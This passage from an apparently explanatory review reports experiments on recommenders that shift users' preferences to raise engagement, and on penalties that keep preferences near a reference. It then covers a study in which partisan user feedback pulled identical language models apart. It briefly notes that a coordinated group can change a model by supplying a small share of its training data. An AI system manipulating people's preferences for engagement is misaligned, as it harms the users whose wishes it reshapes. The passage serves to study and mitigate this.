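| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement (first column) by about 30% but greatly improved its other two scores. The penalized long-horizon recommender also did better on those two scores than the penalized myopic one, because it could plan to keep preferences near the reference. So once a developer has added a suitable reference, a longer horizon can help protect people's preferences.

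These results come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. When the researchers had to learn this from past behavior, the penalty still worked, but their estimates were sometimes quite inaccurate. They also acknowledge that any list of "safe" changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless ones. Random recommendations only roughly approximate having no recommender.

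Using a person's original preferences as the reference can even make that person worse off. In another example from the 2024 paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judges everything by his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

### When users steer the model

A model that adapts quickly to its users is also easier for them to steer. As the seventh section showed, a coordinated group can sometimes change a model by supplying a small share of its training data. Users with similar views who choose the same model can do this without coordinating.

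Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated political feedback. In each pair, one model got 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other got 90% from Republicans. The researchers then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the type of model.

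Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers didn't train any pairs on the same mix of feedback. But in all five runs for each type of model, the answers differed on average in the expected political direction. With a weaker training setting, the differences were much smaller, and two of the model types disagreed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing between four models, each of which learned from its own users. Small initial differences could grow as the models attracted different people and adapted to them. The more responsive the models were, the less politically divided their users had to be for this to happen.

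Pulling every model back towards a shared baseline, which works like a fixed reference, reduced the effect, and so did pooling feedback from all users. In a small experiment with a single run per condition, full pooling cut the disagreement between paired models from 32% to 4%. But a developer that pools feedback still has to decide how much weight to give each group, and a model that no single group can steer will also respond less to a group whose needs really are different.
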